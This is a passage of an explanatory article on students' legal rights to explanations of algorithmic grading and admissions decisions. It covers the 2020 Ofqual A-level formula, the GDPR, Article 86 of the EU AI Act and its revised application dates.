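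Lenders in the United States work under an older and narrower rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give a refused applicant specific reasons, or to tell the applicant of the right to request them. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. A lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants, so the choice of baseline is open here too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the Act would still require specific reasons, though not an explanation of what would have changed the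 result.

### A published formula and 2020's A-level grades

England has already tried publishing the method without explaining individual results. The government cancelled the 2020 A-level exams, which decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then had the grades standardised by a statistical method. It described the method in a report of more than 300 pages, published on results day, 13 August.

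No deep network was involved. The core of the method fits on one line:

P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of a school's students who should get a certain grade in a subject, and C is the share who got it in recent years. The term q is the share predicted from earlier exam results for this year's students, and p is the share predicted in the same way for their predecessors. The term r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available.

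Take an invented class of 20 in which C is 10 per cent for grade A, q is 20, p is 15 and r is 0.8. P is then 14 per cent, or about three students. If a teacher gave four students an A, the one ranked fourth would probably get a B. In a class of this size her teacher's grade had no influence on the result, only her rank did. (For very small classes, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades.)

The final grade was lower than the teacher's in 39.1 per cent of cases. It was one grade lower in 35.6 per cent, two lower in 3.3 per cent and three lower in 0.2 per cent. The student in the example could read the formula, but it contained no term for her own work. She also could not use it without her school's figures and her rank, which schools had to keep confidential until the results were out. She needed an explanation such as "You were ranked fourth, and the method allowed three As." That would have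 explained her grade without answering many students' objection that a school's past results should not limit what its current students could get. On 17 August the government gave up the method and let students have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

The GDPR's special rules for automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, said Ofqual's position was that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. If Ofqual was right, these rules did not apply, however little a teacher could do about the outcome.

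### Schools and universities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by purpose in Annex III. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises the education entries, which include systems intended to decide on access or admission, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer the learning process), assess what level of education is appropriate for someone, and watch for forbidden behaviour during tests.

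The network that gave the library essay a 3 fits the list well because it evaluates a learning outcome. A model that selects pupils for an advanced course also fits well. The estimate behind the school's warning letters is less certain to fit because it predicts a result instead of evaluating one, though a school might use it to steer a pupil's learning. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in education is high-risk. The 2020 method might not count as AI at all, since the Act is not meant to cover computers that only carry out rules defined solely by people.

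Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give the explanation, so a student would ask her school or university, not the software company. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused university place would very probably qualify, but a single mark on a homework essay or a letter that only gives a warning might not.

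The right under Article 86 does not apply to systems for critical infrastructure, or where EU or national law makes an exception. It also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does, in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

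| | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Based solely on automated processing | Based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III |
| Who explains | The controller, who decides how and why the data are used | The deployer |
| Subject of the explanation | The logic involved | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The difference in the first row matters most in education. If a university rejects an applicant by software alone, she can rely on the GDPR and the CK judgment. If an admissions officer considers the software's ranking but makes the actual decision, the GDPR right no longer applies, and Article 86 can apply instead. The university might answer, "The software ranked you 212th of 900, and the officer rejected everyone below 200 after reading their files." That answer covers the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it does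 not explain why she was ranked 212th.

BEUC would not be satisfied with that. It argues that the Court's standard carries over to Article 86 because both concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful". It also wants the explanation to be detailed enough for people to recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, before they complain to a market surveillance authority. The right to complain exists, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces its text, but the rest is what BEUC, a consumer group, hopes the guidelines will say. The Court was interpreting the GDPR rather than the Act, and a list of attributions or counterfactuals could not reveal biased training data or an official who approved every suggestion without reading it.

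### Which date applies

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most of its rules would apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including AI systems used in education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

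Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the general application date, because the amending regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave the same date before the amendment.

A student may not be able to use the right yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the provision that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. A university could argue that no such system legally exists until December 2027. A student could reply that Annex III already lists the system, that lawmakers justified the delay by the lack of standards and national authorities, and that a university can explain a rejection without either.

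The transitional rules favour the university. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed duties begin, the amended Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this limit covers Article 86 and every grading or admissions system in use today. It also covers later copies of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities, presumably including those made for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

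For now, a student has the strongest claim when software alone made the decision, because the GDPR applies regardless of these dates. If a teacher or admissions officer made the final decision, the student may have to persuade a court that Article 86 already protects her.
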